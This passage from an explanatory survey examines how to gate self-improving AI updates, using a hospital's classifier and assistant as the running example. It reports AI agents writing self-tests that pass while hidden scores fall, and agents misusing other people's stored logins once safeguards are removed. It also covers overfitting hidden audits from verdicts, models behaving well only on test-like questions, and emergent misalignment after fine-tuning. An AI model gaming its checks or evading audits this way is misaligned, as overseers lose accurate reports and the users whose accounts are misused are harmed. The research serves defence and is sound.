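Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Updates could change only 147,456 numbers, all in small matrices added to the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, was 16.3 after fine-tuning. A change counted as safe if it kept perplexity below twice that value, 32.6, which left a margin of 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of 100 outside it. Scrivens reports a false acceptance rate of zero and a true acceptance rate of 0.352.

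These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the clean result may be due to a cap on the radius. Scrivens estimated *L* from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five, which gave 0.168. Dividing 16.3 by 0.168 gives a radius of about 97, but the experiment capped the radius at 2.53. The eight unsafe changes were more than 1.5 times the capped radius from the centre. Any that were also within about 38 times that radius lay inside the ball that the formula allowed, which would mean that the estimate of *L* was too low.

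The acceptance rate is the 50 safe changes inside the ball divided by all 142 safe changes tested, so it depends on how many points Scrivens tested outside the ball. Fifty successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%, and real training doesn't move weights in random directions.

Scrivens also derives constants for language models by formula, without this kind of estimation. With these constants, the weights leave the ball after only about 3.5 training steps for GPT-2 and 2.3 for a model with 7 billion parameters.

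#### What the verifier must already know

The ball verifier cannot accept anything without a version known to be safe, that version's true margin, a valid Lipschitz constant and a list of the situations that matter. A gate based on tests needs only the list. The comparison between 87 and 500,000 treats the verifier's requirements as already met, but limits the test-based gate to a small, fixed amount of evidence.

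The two kinds of gate also differ less fundamentally than Scrivens suggests. The ball verifier is a yes-or-no rule based on a measurement, the distance from the known version. The theorem does not apply to it because no unsafe candidate lies inside the ball, so the assumption of overlap is false for that measurement. The theorem would also not apply to any other gate that used the same distance.

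A fixed ball also limits what the accepted updates can achieve, since even a million of them could all be small movements around the February classifier. To go further, the hospital would have to establish a new centre and a new margin. If it measured the margin on a sample of X-rays, as Scrivens did with text, it would need fresh data and would bring back the chance of error that the verifier was meant to remove. For the triage classifier, the two methods would probably work best together. A large test every few months could establish a new centre, and a certified region around it could cover small changes to the last layer between tests.

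## Keeping the tests independent of the system being updated

The calculations for test evidence assume that the candidate did not influence the cases used to judge it. A system that helps update itself can break that assumption by writing the tests, editing the gate, or learning what a hidden test contains from repeated verdicts. None of these requires intent to cheat, and a human development team can do all of them too.

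### Tests that the system writes for itself

Self-improving agents often write their own tests, because people can't write a new specification after every edit. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao et al., 2026) measured how well such tests track real performance. Seven language models each wrote programs to play five Atari games, along with tests for them, and revised both over ten rounds. The researchers then ran the final programs in hidden games where the controls behaved slightly differently, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action.

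All 35 combinations of model and game finished with a score of at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 did worse than random play in the hidden games. Some models never found a strategy that worked, and others found one and then lost it. In one run of Breakout, the hidden score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the program kept passing nearly all of its own tests.

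Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to overwrite useful strategies and write tests too easy to catch the loss, while stronger models are more stable but still write tests that don't match real conditions. Their figures only loosely support the claim about stability. In one Breakout comparison, GPT-5.5 lost 9.5 points between its best version and its last, while MiniMax-M2.7 lost only 2.3, though its best version had scored just 3.6. The figures do show that using a strong model doesn't remove the mismatch between tests and real conditions. GPT-5.5 had perfect scores on its own tests in all five games but did worse than random play in two of them.

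Stricter rules for the tests didn't help much either. One rule allowed the agent only to strengthen its tests, and another required each candidate to beat a trivial program. In Breakout, each rule gave four of the six models lower final scores than they had with no rule. An agent can add many demanding tests of situations that rarely occur.

Uninformative tests also limit how accurate any gate can be. A gate's false acceptance rate and false rejection rate must add up to at least 1 − *TV*. Here *TV* is the total variation distance, the largest difference, over all sets of possible test results, between the probability that a good candidate's results fall in the set and the probability that a bad candidate's do. If the gate uses a single pass-or-fail test that 95% of good candidates and 90% of bad ones pass, *TV* is 0.05 and the two error rates add up to at least 0.95. A gate that accepts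 only the candidates that pass, and all of them, has exactly that total, with a false acceptance rate of 0.90 and a false rejection rate of 0.05.

#### A hidden audit with a one-bit answer

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. The agent keeps its own tests for finding bugs, but they no longer decide what gets accepted:

1. Software outside the agent's control runs the candidate and the incumbent on a fixed set of hidden games.
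2. It accepts the candidate unless its score is lower than the incumbent's by more than a set margin.
3. After a rejection, the agent goes back to the incumbent program and the incumbent tests.
4. The agent learns only whether the gate accepted or rejected the candidate.

In Breakout, all six models reached higher final scores with SEAL than with no gate. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 30.0 with SEAL and 7.9 with no gate. However, the number of candidates differed between conditions, so extra attempts could explain some of the gain. A smaller comparison gave every condition the same number of candidates and averaged the results across four models.

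| | No gate | Gate using the agent's own tests | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final hidden score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Loss since the best version | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Most of the improvement came from a gate that could reject a candidate and keep the incumbent, even when the gate relied on the agent's own tests. The hidden audit added a useful but modest 1.5 points. In three other games, SEAL did better than no gate in 9 of 12 comparisons and tied in 2.

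Limiting the audit's output to a single bit may also help. When the agent could see the audit's numerical scores, five of the six models did worse in Breakout and the sixth did equally well. The largest drop in the average was from 35.1 to 12.7, but each average covers only three runs, and the runs varied widely.

A hidden audit can still be wrong. In one run, it accepted an update that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the score in the separate hidden evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL also compares each candidate only with the last accepted version, which makes it vulnerable to bio-creep. The hospital could use the hidden audit but compare each candidate with every accepted version. Radiologists outside the training team would choose and label the test X-rays.

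### Separating the proposer from the approver

Good tests are of little use if the system can change the pass mark, so the component that proposes updates should not be able to approve them or modify the component that approves them.

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a harness they built. A harness consists of the prompts, notes, rules and tool settings around a language model whose weights stay fixed. Their agent can write rules for its own future behaviour, such as checking a file's path before deleting anything. It can also search and retire these rules and inspect records of its failures, but it has no tool for editing the evaluator, the gate, the stored test cases or the log of accepted rules.

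1. After each turn, an evaluation service scores the agent's progress. It raises an alarm if progress stalls or drops well below its earlier best.
2. If a closer check confirms a failure, the runtime saves the session and leaves the agent a notice.
3. The agent reads the notice and writes a rule intended to prevent the failure.
4. The runtime replays up to three sessions with that kind of failure, this time with the new rule in force. It also replays up to two protected cases, which are saved sessions that scored well on at least some measures.
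5. The runtime keeps the rule if the measure it was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no measure falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session. Otherwise it normally retires the rule, though it can retry an inconclusive replay.

A rule can already influence the agent's behaviour during its trial, so the trial is closer to a probation period than to a gate, which acts before a change takes effect. The hospital would have to run such trials on a copy of its assistant.

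#### What the gate rejected

Tayebati and colleagues tested four language models on office-style tasks, command-line tasks and customer service. Over 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules. The runtime kept 1,244 and retired 1,062.

Replay led to 383 of the rejections. In 211 of these (55%), the rule fixed the failure it was written for but made a protected case worse. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211, which is about a quarter of the rules that replay decided. The same could easily happen at the hospital, where a rule telling the assistant to answer in one sentence might stop complaints about long replies but also remove the warning that no radiologist has read the X-ray.

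The figure of 211 could be too high or too low. Agents behave somewhat randomly, and the researchers didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict, so some of the apparent harm may be chance. The gate must also have missed some real harm, because it had at most two protected cases per trial.

When replay was impossible, the runtime used a much weaker trial with no protected cases. It monitored the next three sessions and kept the rule if the failure stopped or its rate fell by at least 0.05. If the earlier failure rate hadn't been recorded, the runtime used a default of 100%, so one session without the failure was enough for the rule to pass. On the command-line tasks, where replay was never available, the runtime accepted all 70 proposed rules.

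#### Did the agents get better?

Average task scores were higher with the harness than with an unmodified agent in all 16 comparisons, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. The larger of those two gains was from 0.701 to 0.723. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test an agent that could keep its rules without passing the gate, so the gains may come from writing rules rather than checking them. The harness raised total spending by 72% and made runs roughly 1.7 to 7 times slower.

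Rules that pass individually can also do harm together. In one run, the agent's advantage over the unmodified version fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. A separate runtime check replayed saved failures with all the rules active. It probably missed the decline because it tested for drops of 0.05 in single cases, and the loss was smaller and spread over many tasks. The decline was clear in only one of the five runs with suitable data, but it is a good reason to test the whole set of rules on fresh tasks periodically.

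The design assumes that the agent isn't trying to get around the gate. Tayebati and colleagues don't claim protection against an agent that manipulates the evaluator or stores its changes somewhere else. An outside evaluator can also make mistakes. During development, the language models that scored the sessions penalised the agent for using the harness's tools, until the researchers corrected the models' instructions.

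### Learning a hidden test from its verdicts

Suppose the hospital keeps 1,000 hidden X-rays and tells developers only whether each candidate passes. The developers could make 50 random changes to the classifier, none of which improves it for patients in general. Some would pass because they happen to improve results on those 1,000 X-rays. If the developers combined the changes that passed, the classifier would do even better on the hidden X-rays but no better on other patients.

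For *n* test cases and an allowed failure probability δ, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in a measured accuracy by √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)). The error can be much larger after the same cases have been used repeatedly.

- If the hospital uses the set once, with *n* = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.043.
- If the developers fix 50 candidates before seeing any verdict, the hospital divides δ by 50, and the bound is 0.062.
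- If each candidate can depend on the earlier verdicts, there are up to 2⁵⁰ possible histories of passes and failures, and each can lead to a different candidate. The hospital has to divide δ by 2⁵⁰, and the bound is 0.138.

A measured accuracy of 0.90 guarantees a true accuracy of at least 0.857 after a single use of the test set, but only 0.762 after 50 adaptive verdicts. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) gives the counting argument behind these bounds and describes a system that automatically tests each new version of a model.

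The bound covers the worst case, in which the developer is an adversary trying to overfit the hidden set, as *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) points out. Ordinary developers seem to overfit much less. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) cite an analysis of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting from normal use of leaderboards.

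#### Fresh cases

The most dependable remedy is to test each candidate on cases that nobody has used before. The guarantee in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires freezing each candidate before collecting the sample used to judge it. The hospital can do this for its monthly update, since new X-rays arrive every day.

Testing each candidate on fresh cases takes a lot of data when developers want many verdicts. To keep the bound at 0.043 for 50 candidates, the hospital would need about 2,060 new X-rays for each, or 103,000 in total. A single reused set of about 10,400 would give the same guarantee, even if the developers adapted to every verdict.

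As a compromise, Renggli and colleagues' system can replace the test set as soon as a candidate passes. Until then, the developers have seen only failures, so each step has just one possible history. This lowers the bound for up to 50 candidates from 0.138 to 0.062. The developers can use the old set for their own experiments.

#### Fewer bits

The hospital can also limit what it tells the developers. Renggli and colleagues' system can send verdicts to a third party whose messages the developers can't read. For 32 tests, an error of at most 5 percentage points and a failure probability of 0.01%, it needs 2,536 labelled cases if the developers never learn the verdicts and 6,279 if they do. But developers who don't see the verdicts can't learn from a failure.

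If they do learn the verdicts, rare acceptances reveal less than frequent ones. With 50 verdicts and at most three acceptances, there are about 21,000 possible histories instead of 2⁵⁰, and the bound is 0.083. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, use this idea in a method called REUSE, which divides an error budget among all the possible histories. With one candidate per round, the share for round *t* after *p* acceptances is

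α / (*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × *H*),

where α is the total budget and *H* is the number of ways to place *p* acceptances among the earlier rounds. For the 20th candidate after two acceptances, *H* is 171, and a budget of 0.05 gives a share of 0.000000058. With fresh data, the budget rule from the previous section would allow 0.00012. The stricter level requires nearly twice as many cases for the same chance of accepting a good candidate, which is still far cheaper than collecting 20 separate sets.

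Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a classifier of forest types, with 200 rounds of proposals from a language model and a reused set of 2,000 cases. For five methods modelled on current self-improving systems, 18% to 21% of accepted updates made no real improvement. REUSE accepted no such updates in 30 runs, and its final gain of 7.02 percentage points was almost the same as the best method's 7.04.

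These results don't show that learning from verdicts caused the false acceptances. A simpler method that corrected only for the number of tests also had no false acceptances. It gained just 2.35 points, probably because it spread its error budget evenly while REUSE used more of it early, when large improvements were available. Overfitting was mild even without correction. For the method that always accepted the best-scoring candidate, the reused set overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points.

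Reporting many separate scores is riskier than reporting one overall score. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of programs that sent each question to one of two models at random, then combining the programs according to the feedback. When the feedback was a single overall score, shown only when a program set a new record, the final program falsely appeared to be the best in 48.5% of trials. This rose to 95.2% when the feedback included separate task scores for every program that no earlier one had clearly beaten. These attacks were deliberate, and the researchers leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. Still, a hospital with 20 invariants should avoid telling developers the exact score on each one every time they test an update.

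#### Noise

Another option is to add a small random amount to each score before comparing it with the pass mark or releasing it. This technique is called differential privacy. If the noise is chosen carefully, no single X-ray has much effect on the answers, so they reveal little about the hidden set. The number of cases needed then grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. A hundred times as many questions would require about ten times as much data, instead of nearly a hundred times as much under the simple counting argument.

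Noise also makes individual verdicts less reliable, so a good candidate close to the pass mark may fail by chance. Adding noise probably isn't worth the trouble for 12 updates a year, but it could be for an automated agent that submits thousands of candidates.

### Candidates that depend on the gate's decision

Even a gate with unlimited test data has a theoretical limit if candidates can be arbitrary programs. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Self-Improvement Problem* whether an automatic gate could accept every real improvement and nothing else. The gate must always return an answer, even though the programs it judges may run forever.

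The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The incumbent scores 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate and works like this:

1. It runs the gate on the incumbent and on its own code.
2. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1.

The candidate is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computer programs, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code as this candidate does. The argument applies to any automatic gate, because such a candidate exists for each one.

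Some obvious changes don't help. A gate that only has to find one improvement in a list still fails, because the program that writes the list can include a similar candidate. Making the gate's decisions random doesn't help either, because a computer could calculate the probability of acceptance and turn the random gate into an ordinary one. Hiding the gate makes the candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn about the gate from its verdicts.

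#### Why limits restore a guarantee

If its limits are fixed in advance, the gate can guarantee that it will return a proposal with a better score than the incumbent's whenever its list contains one. Suppose the list has at most 20 proposals, each runs for at most a million steps, and the score counts only what happens within those steps. The gate can then run every proposal and compare its score with the incumbent's.

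The troublesome candidate, which tries to run the gate inside itself, no longer works. Running the gate takes more than a million steps, so the candidate times out before producing an answer and scores 0.

This guarantee covers only the limited score, which can rise while real performance falls. In an example based on Moser and colleagues' proof, the incumbent solves ten tasks correctly but takes longer than the time limit. Each update makes the program answer one task quickly and get another wrong.

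| Updates accepted | Correct within the time limit | Correct without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because the limited score always improves. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally evaluating with a larger time limit, which would reveal the loss.

#### What the theorem says about ordinary updates

The theorem implies very little about ordinary updates. It establishes that each gate fails on at least one candidate, but not how often such candidates occur. The hospital's triage classifier performs a fixed number of calculations on each X-ray and contains no copy of the gate, so retraining it won't produce such a candidate. The hospital is uncertain about the March version because it has a limited number of X-rays.

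The theorem also doesn't rule out a gate that is always safe but misses some improvements, such as the Gödel machine's. Moser and colleagues accept that their result for gates is close to Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about other programs. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults people, but this isn't evidence that people would judge better.

The result is more relevant to the hospital's assistant if the assistant can run code and knows how the gate works. Even then, it seems more likely that an updated assistant would fail in a simpler way, by behaving well on questions that look like tests and badly on the ward. It could do this without running the gate or referring to its own code. Time limits wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant really would score well on the tests. Taking test questions from recent ward conversations would work better, because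 it would make tests harder for the assistant to recognize.

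## Catching updates that pass every test but remove protection

Two updates that are each safe alone can be unsafe together if they remove overlapping safeguards. Suppose the hospital's assistant has two rules about unread X-rays. One requires it to look for a radiologist's signed report before describing an image, and the other requires it to refer all questions about unread images to the radiologist. Either rule is enough to stop it from calling an unread X-ray clear. If an update deletes only the first rule, the assistant answers faster and makes no new mistakes, so the update passes even a well-hidden test. A later update that deletes the second rule then removes the remaining protection.

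*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) calls the first change a masked deletion because the remaining safeguard hides its effect. The paper measures the lost protection by the safeguard margin, the smallest number of further safeguards whose loss would let harm through. The first deletion reduced the assistant's margin from 2 to 1.

### Harm under every combination of safeguards

So and colleagues studied agents in two simulated environments. In AppWorld, an agent carries out tasks in apps such as Gmail and Amazon, using notes that contain passwords. In some tasks, the note for the app holds another person's working login, which the agent never needs. An automatic check records harm if the agent acts through that person's account. The agent's harness has four written safeguards:

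- Owner labels: each note names the person it belongs to.
- Matching: the agent may use a stored login only if it matches the requester's own.
- Account check: after logging in, the agent confirms that the account is the requester's.
- Caution: the agent must never act on another person's account.

In OpsSim, an agent clears outdated entries from a computer service. The notes sometimes include a suggested shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. The safeguards are instructions for the agent to stay within the request, ask the owner before deleting, limit its use of administrator rights and rehearse any bulk deletion.

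Four safeguards can each be present or absent, and So and colleagues measured harm for all 16 combinations. The table gives the share of AppWorld harm cases in which the agent misused a login. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the study's main model, and Qwen3-30B is much weaker.

| Other safeguards present | DeepSeek, with owner labels | DeepSeek, without labels | Qwen3-30B, with owner labels | Qwen3-30B, without labels |
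|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, account check, caution | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 36.7% |
| Matching, account check | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Matching, caution | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Account check, caution | 0% | 5.8% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Matching | 0% | 0.8% | 13.3% | 60.0% |
| Account check | 0% | 41.7% | 13.3% | 40.0% |
| Caution | 0% | 16.7% | 10.0% | 46.7% |
| None | 0% | 69.2% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

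So and colleagues count a harness as protected if its harm rate is at most 5%. With DeepSeek, either owner labels or matching alone is enough to meet that limit. The full set has a margin of 2, because removing both leaves a harm rate of 5.8%, just over the limit. A rate of 5% or less would have made the margin 3.

### Why a harm audit misses the loss

The gates in this study usually tested a candidate on 40 tasks, about four of them harm cases. After a masked deletion, the candidate is still protected, so each harm case has at most a 5% chance of revealing new harm. The chance that all four reveal none is at least 0.95⁴, or 81%, so the audit detects the deletion at most 19% of the time. New harm actually averaged 1.6%, which lowers the chance of detection to about 6%.

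A 32-case audit has an 80% chance of detecting a 5% increase in harm, and a 100-case audit has the same chance of detecting a 1.6% increase. But some masked deletions cause no immediate harm. With owner labels in place, DeepSeek misused no logins under any combination of the other three rules, so even a very large audit of the candidate might find nothing. The audit measures current harm, while the deletion removes protection against a later failure.

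### Which deletions the gates accepted

So and colleagues ran 411 series of updates under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, a program proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard at each step, usually for eight steps. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely. Because most of the deletions were deliberate, the study can show how gates respond to them but not how often real systems lose safeguards.

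A greedy gate accepts any candidate that completes more tasks than the current version, while a paired-test gate also requires the gain to be statistically significant. In AppWorld with DeepSeek, the greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions and the paired-test gate accepted 4%. Five of the six series with the greedy gate ended unprotected, compared with none of the six with the paired-test gate.

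Most of the greedy gate's acceptances were due to chance. It accepted 63% of masked deletions, but it would also have accepted 36% of edits that changed nothing. The gains did not carry over to new tasks. The final greedy harnesses solved 35.8% of new harmless tasks, compared with 40% for the original.

The paired test is safer mainly because it rejects nearly everything. It would pass a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. The paired test also has no error budget, so its risk grows with each proposal. In the researchers' projections, 19% of paired-test series would be unprotected after 64 steps and 77% after 200.

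#### Larger batches admit cheaper deletions

Safeguards can also make an agent less productive. In a version of OpsSim that allowed only three steps per task, DeepSeek completed 30% of harmless tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting a safeguard then really does improve task success, so a gate that measures task success more accurately is more likely to approve the deletion.

If *g* is the average gain per task, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions and *n* is the number of tasks, the chance that a paired test accepts a deletion at the 5% level is roughly

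Φ(*g*√*n*/σ − 1.645).

If a deletion has no effect, *g* is zero and the chance is 5% for any number of tasks. If it raises task success even slightly, the chance increases with *n*.

Suppose a safeguard makes the agent fail 15% of tasks and deleting it causes no new failures. The exact paired test requires at least five tasks that only the candidate completes, because the probability of five wins in a row by chance is 1/32 (3.1%), while the probability of four is 6.3%. A batch of 20 tasks contains three such wins on average and has a 17% chance of containing five or more. With 40 tasks, the average is six and the chance is 74%.

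The experiments had similar results. At a cost of 15%, all six harnesses kept their protection under gates with 20 tasks and lost it under gates with 40. At a cost of 3%, all six kept it under gates with 40 tasks, but five lost it under gates with 120. The 120-task result is less certain because So and colleagues drew those batches with repeats from a pool of 60 tasks. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 acceptances.

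So and colleagues registered 177 predictions during the study, of which 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Only 7 of the 14 tests behind the main claims held as stated, although none of the failures reversed a claim. The explanation based on chance deserves some caution because they adopted it after a different predicted effect in AppWorld failed to replicate. The batch-size claim has better support. They committed to seven predictions about batch size and the share of harm cases before those runs, and all seven held.

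### Reusing the harness with a weaker model

A lost safeguard may become important when someone changes the model. In one AppWorld series, a gate that audited every harm case in its batch accepted the deletion of three of the four safeguards, leaving only the matching rule. The resulting harness misused logins in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B. With all four safeguards, Qwen3-30B misused no logins in 40 runs.

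The other series showed a similar pattern. Among harnesses that still protected DeepSeek, those from gates without a paired test led to misuse in 30% of Qwen3-30B runs, compared with 0.4% for those from paired-test gates. Qwen3-30B depended mainly on owner labels. It misused logins in 89 of 200 runs without the labels, and in 2 of 200 runs with the labels and at least one other safeguard.

Qwen3-30B also completed only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few operators would choose it for this work. With two stronger models, the difference between the two groups of harnesses was only 2.5 percentage points. The experiment shows that hidden losses can cause harm after a swap, but its largest figures probably overstate the risk of a typical swap. The hospital is more likely to face a milder case, such as sending simple questions to a cheaper model.

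### Removing each safeguard in turn

The most direct way to find lost redundancy is to test what happens when another safeguard fails. So and colleagues built a gate that does this, which they call margin-aware:

1. The gate first checks that the candidate completes more tasks than the incumbent.
2. It makes copies of the candidate, each with a different safeguard removed.
3. It runs each copy on 30 harm cases.
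4. It accepts the candidate only if every copy has a harm rate of at most 5%, which means no more than one harmful run in 30.

Suppose the incumbent has owner labels, matching and caution, and an update would delete the labels. According to the table, the candidate's harm rate with DeepSeek is 2.5%, so an ordinary audit should pass it. The new gate also tests the candidate without matching. With only caution left, the harm rate is 16.7%, so the gate should reject the update.

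The next table compares this gate with others, each on six AppWorld series. The large audit used 120 harm runs to test each new version that the greedy gate would accept.

| Gate | Unprotected series | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B | Extra harm runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | None |
| Greedy with audit of each batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | None beyond the batch |
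| Greedy with large audit | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 120 per version |
| Margin-aware | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 30 per safeguard |
| Paired test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | None |

The large audit prevented immediate harm, but five of its six final harnesses had a margin of only 1. With about the same amount of computation, the margin-aware gate kept more safeguards in all six matched series. The paired test did better still, but only because the safeguards in AppWorld barely lowered task performance. In three-step OpsSim, where safeguards lowered it much more, four of the paired test's first six series with DeepSeek ended unprotected. The margin-aware gate kept all six protected, but its final harnesses completed 35 percentage points fewer harmless tasks than the greedy ones.

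Removing safeguards one at a time takes 120 extra runs for a candidate with four safeguards, and all six AppWorld series together took 1,228. Also testing the removal of every pair would add 180 runs per candidate. With ten safeguards, single removals would take 300 runs and pairs another 1,350, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

Thirty runs are also too few to be reliable near the limit. A copy with a true harm rate of 10% would pass 18% of the time, and the gate wrongly accepted 4 of 22 candidates. Someone must first identify the safeguards, and the method can miss changes to their wording. When a language model rewrote the harness freely, the gate let it weaken the matching rule in all three series.

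### Drift across rules and memory

An agent's behaviour can also drift even when no update deletes a safeguard. Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that the main danger in self-modifying agents is a series of reasonable updates that add up to behaviour nobody authorised. This resembles bio-creep in measured performance, but the change may be in something no test measures.

Tallam divides an agent into five layers: its original training, its later alignment training, its written description of itself, its memory, and any changes to its weights during use. Total drift is the sum of α × *d* over the layers, where *d* is how far a layer has moved and α is its importance for safety. Reviewers can compare two versions of the written description line by line. They can also read the agent's memory, but can't easily tell how much it will influence the agent's behaviour. They can judge changes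 to weights almost only by their effects. Total drift can therefore grow faster than the part reviewers can see. Nobody has measured the α values, so the formula helps organise the argument but can't predict how fast a real agent will drift.

Tallam tested part of this argument on an agent running GPT-4.1 mini. The agent began with a description that told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a decisive, action-first description, let the agent store memories of conversations, and then restored the original. Another model rated how strongly the answers showed the decisive style on a scale from 1 to 7.

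| Condition | Decisive style |
|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 |
| Edited description with memories | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

The share of the change that remained was (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0), or 68%. The test had only five tasks, and the agent may have been following requests in the remembered conversations, which included users asking for quick answers with few caveats. The result is still good evidence that restoring the assistant's page of rules may not restore its behaviour, so the hospital's rollback should include the notes.

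A second experiment tested two small models from different suppliers and measured how much the meaning of their answers had changed. The remaining share was 78% for one and 80% for the other. This is much weaker evidence, because the "memories" were 50 general technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the edited description. Once Tallam restored the original description, nothing from the edit was left in the model's input, so the remaining difference must have come from the added memories or from ordinary variation between runs. Tallam acknowledges that the experiment can't separate lasting effects of memory from a general response to a changed context.

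### Why change-impact analysis fails for weights

Software engineers limit retesting with change-impact analysis. They trace which parts of a program depend on the changed part and rerun the tests for those parts. If an engineer changes how the reading queue displays dates, the code that controls permissions may not depend on the changed code. A language model has no comparable separation, because the same weights help produce answers on many subjects.

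In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the rate of such answers was about 50%. Researchers call this broad change emergent misalignment.

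Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. Nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. An engineer who looked only at the code would have expected the same result with or without that request. Filtering the data may not help either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, reports a related experiment in which training on number sequences from a misaligned model could cause misalignment even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

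#### Replications and limits

The effect varies greatly between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that the original researchers had chosen the eight questions behind the 20% figure because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

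In five of the seven cases where the effect appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping training early while keeping at least 90% of the new coding skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that this would work, based on their results with a 32-billion-parameter model. Early stopping is a sensible precaution, but the hospital would still need to test the version it chose.

Small features of the data can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, largely because of a difference in response length. After removing that difference, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

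Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models after fine-tuning each on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of behaviour on 3,202 test items outside the subject of the training data. Each score is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. The fine-tuning method left many components of Qwen3.8-27B untouched, which may explain why the model's scores barely changed.

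Their results also show how a short test can miss harmful changes. On the usual eight questions, models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Training on one set of bad mathematics data also produced a rate of 0.00 but raised the deception score by 0.31. These figures come from one training run per combination and rely on language models as judges, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

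Some remedies for misalignment can hide it from a gate. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three: mixing in harmless data, training on good answers afterwards, and adding training instructions that account for the bad behaviour. The treated models could pass standard tests but become misaligned when a prompt contained certain cues. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the remedies also reduced misalignment when the cues were present, so they are still useful.

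Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which answers would become less aligned. Testers may eventually be able to use such predictions to decide where to look first, but they should still run the other tests.

Most of these experiments used deliberately bad training data, so the hospital shouldn't expect similar effects from fine-tuning its assistant on good ward answers. But it still can't assume that fine-tuning will affect only answers on that subject. After any change to the assistant's weights, it should rerun all its safety tests, including those that seem unrelated to the change.

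### Choosing what to freeze and what to retest

The hospital could start by freezing its safety rules so that automatic updates can't edit them. In three-step OpsSim, freezing only the rule to ask the owner kept all six series protected and lowered task success by 5 percentage points, far less than the margin-aware gate did. The hospital would need to know which rule is sufficient, and other text can still undermine a frozen rule. When So and colleagues ran GEPA, an existing tool that improves prompts automatically, three times, all three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word, but two had a new note template with an instruction to log in with the stored details. With Qwen3-30B, those two harnesses misused logins in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none in 80 for the original harness.

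Testing a system with its safeguards removed one at a time is worth the effort when someone wants to delete or shorten a safety rule. The test can reveal lost redundancy that an ordinary audit misses, but the result applies only to the model, tasks and safeguards tested. Testers must also be able to switch off each safeguard separately, which they usually can't do with behaviors stored in a model's weights.

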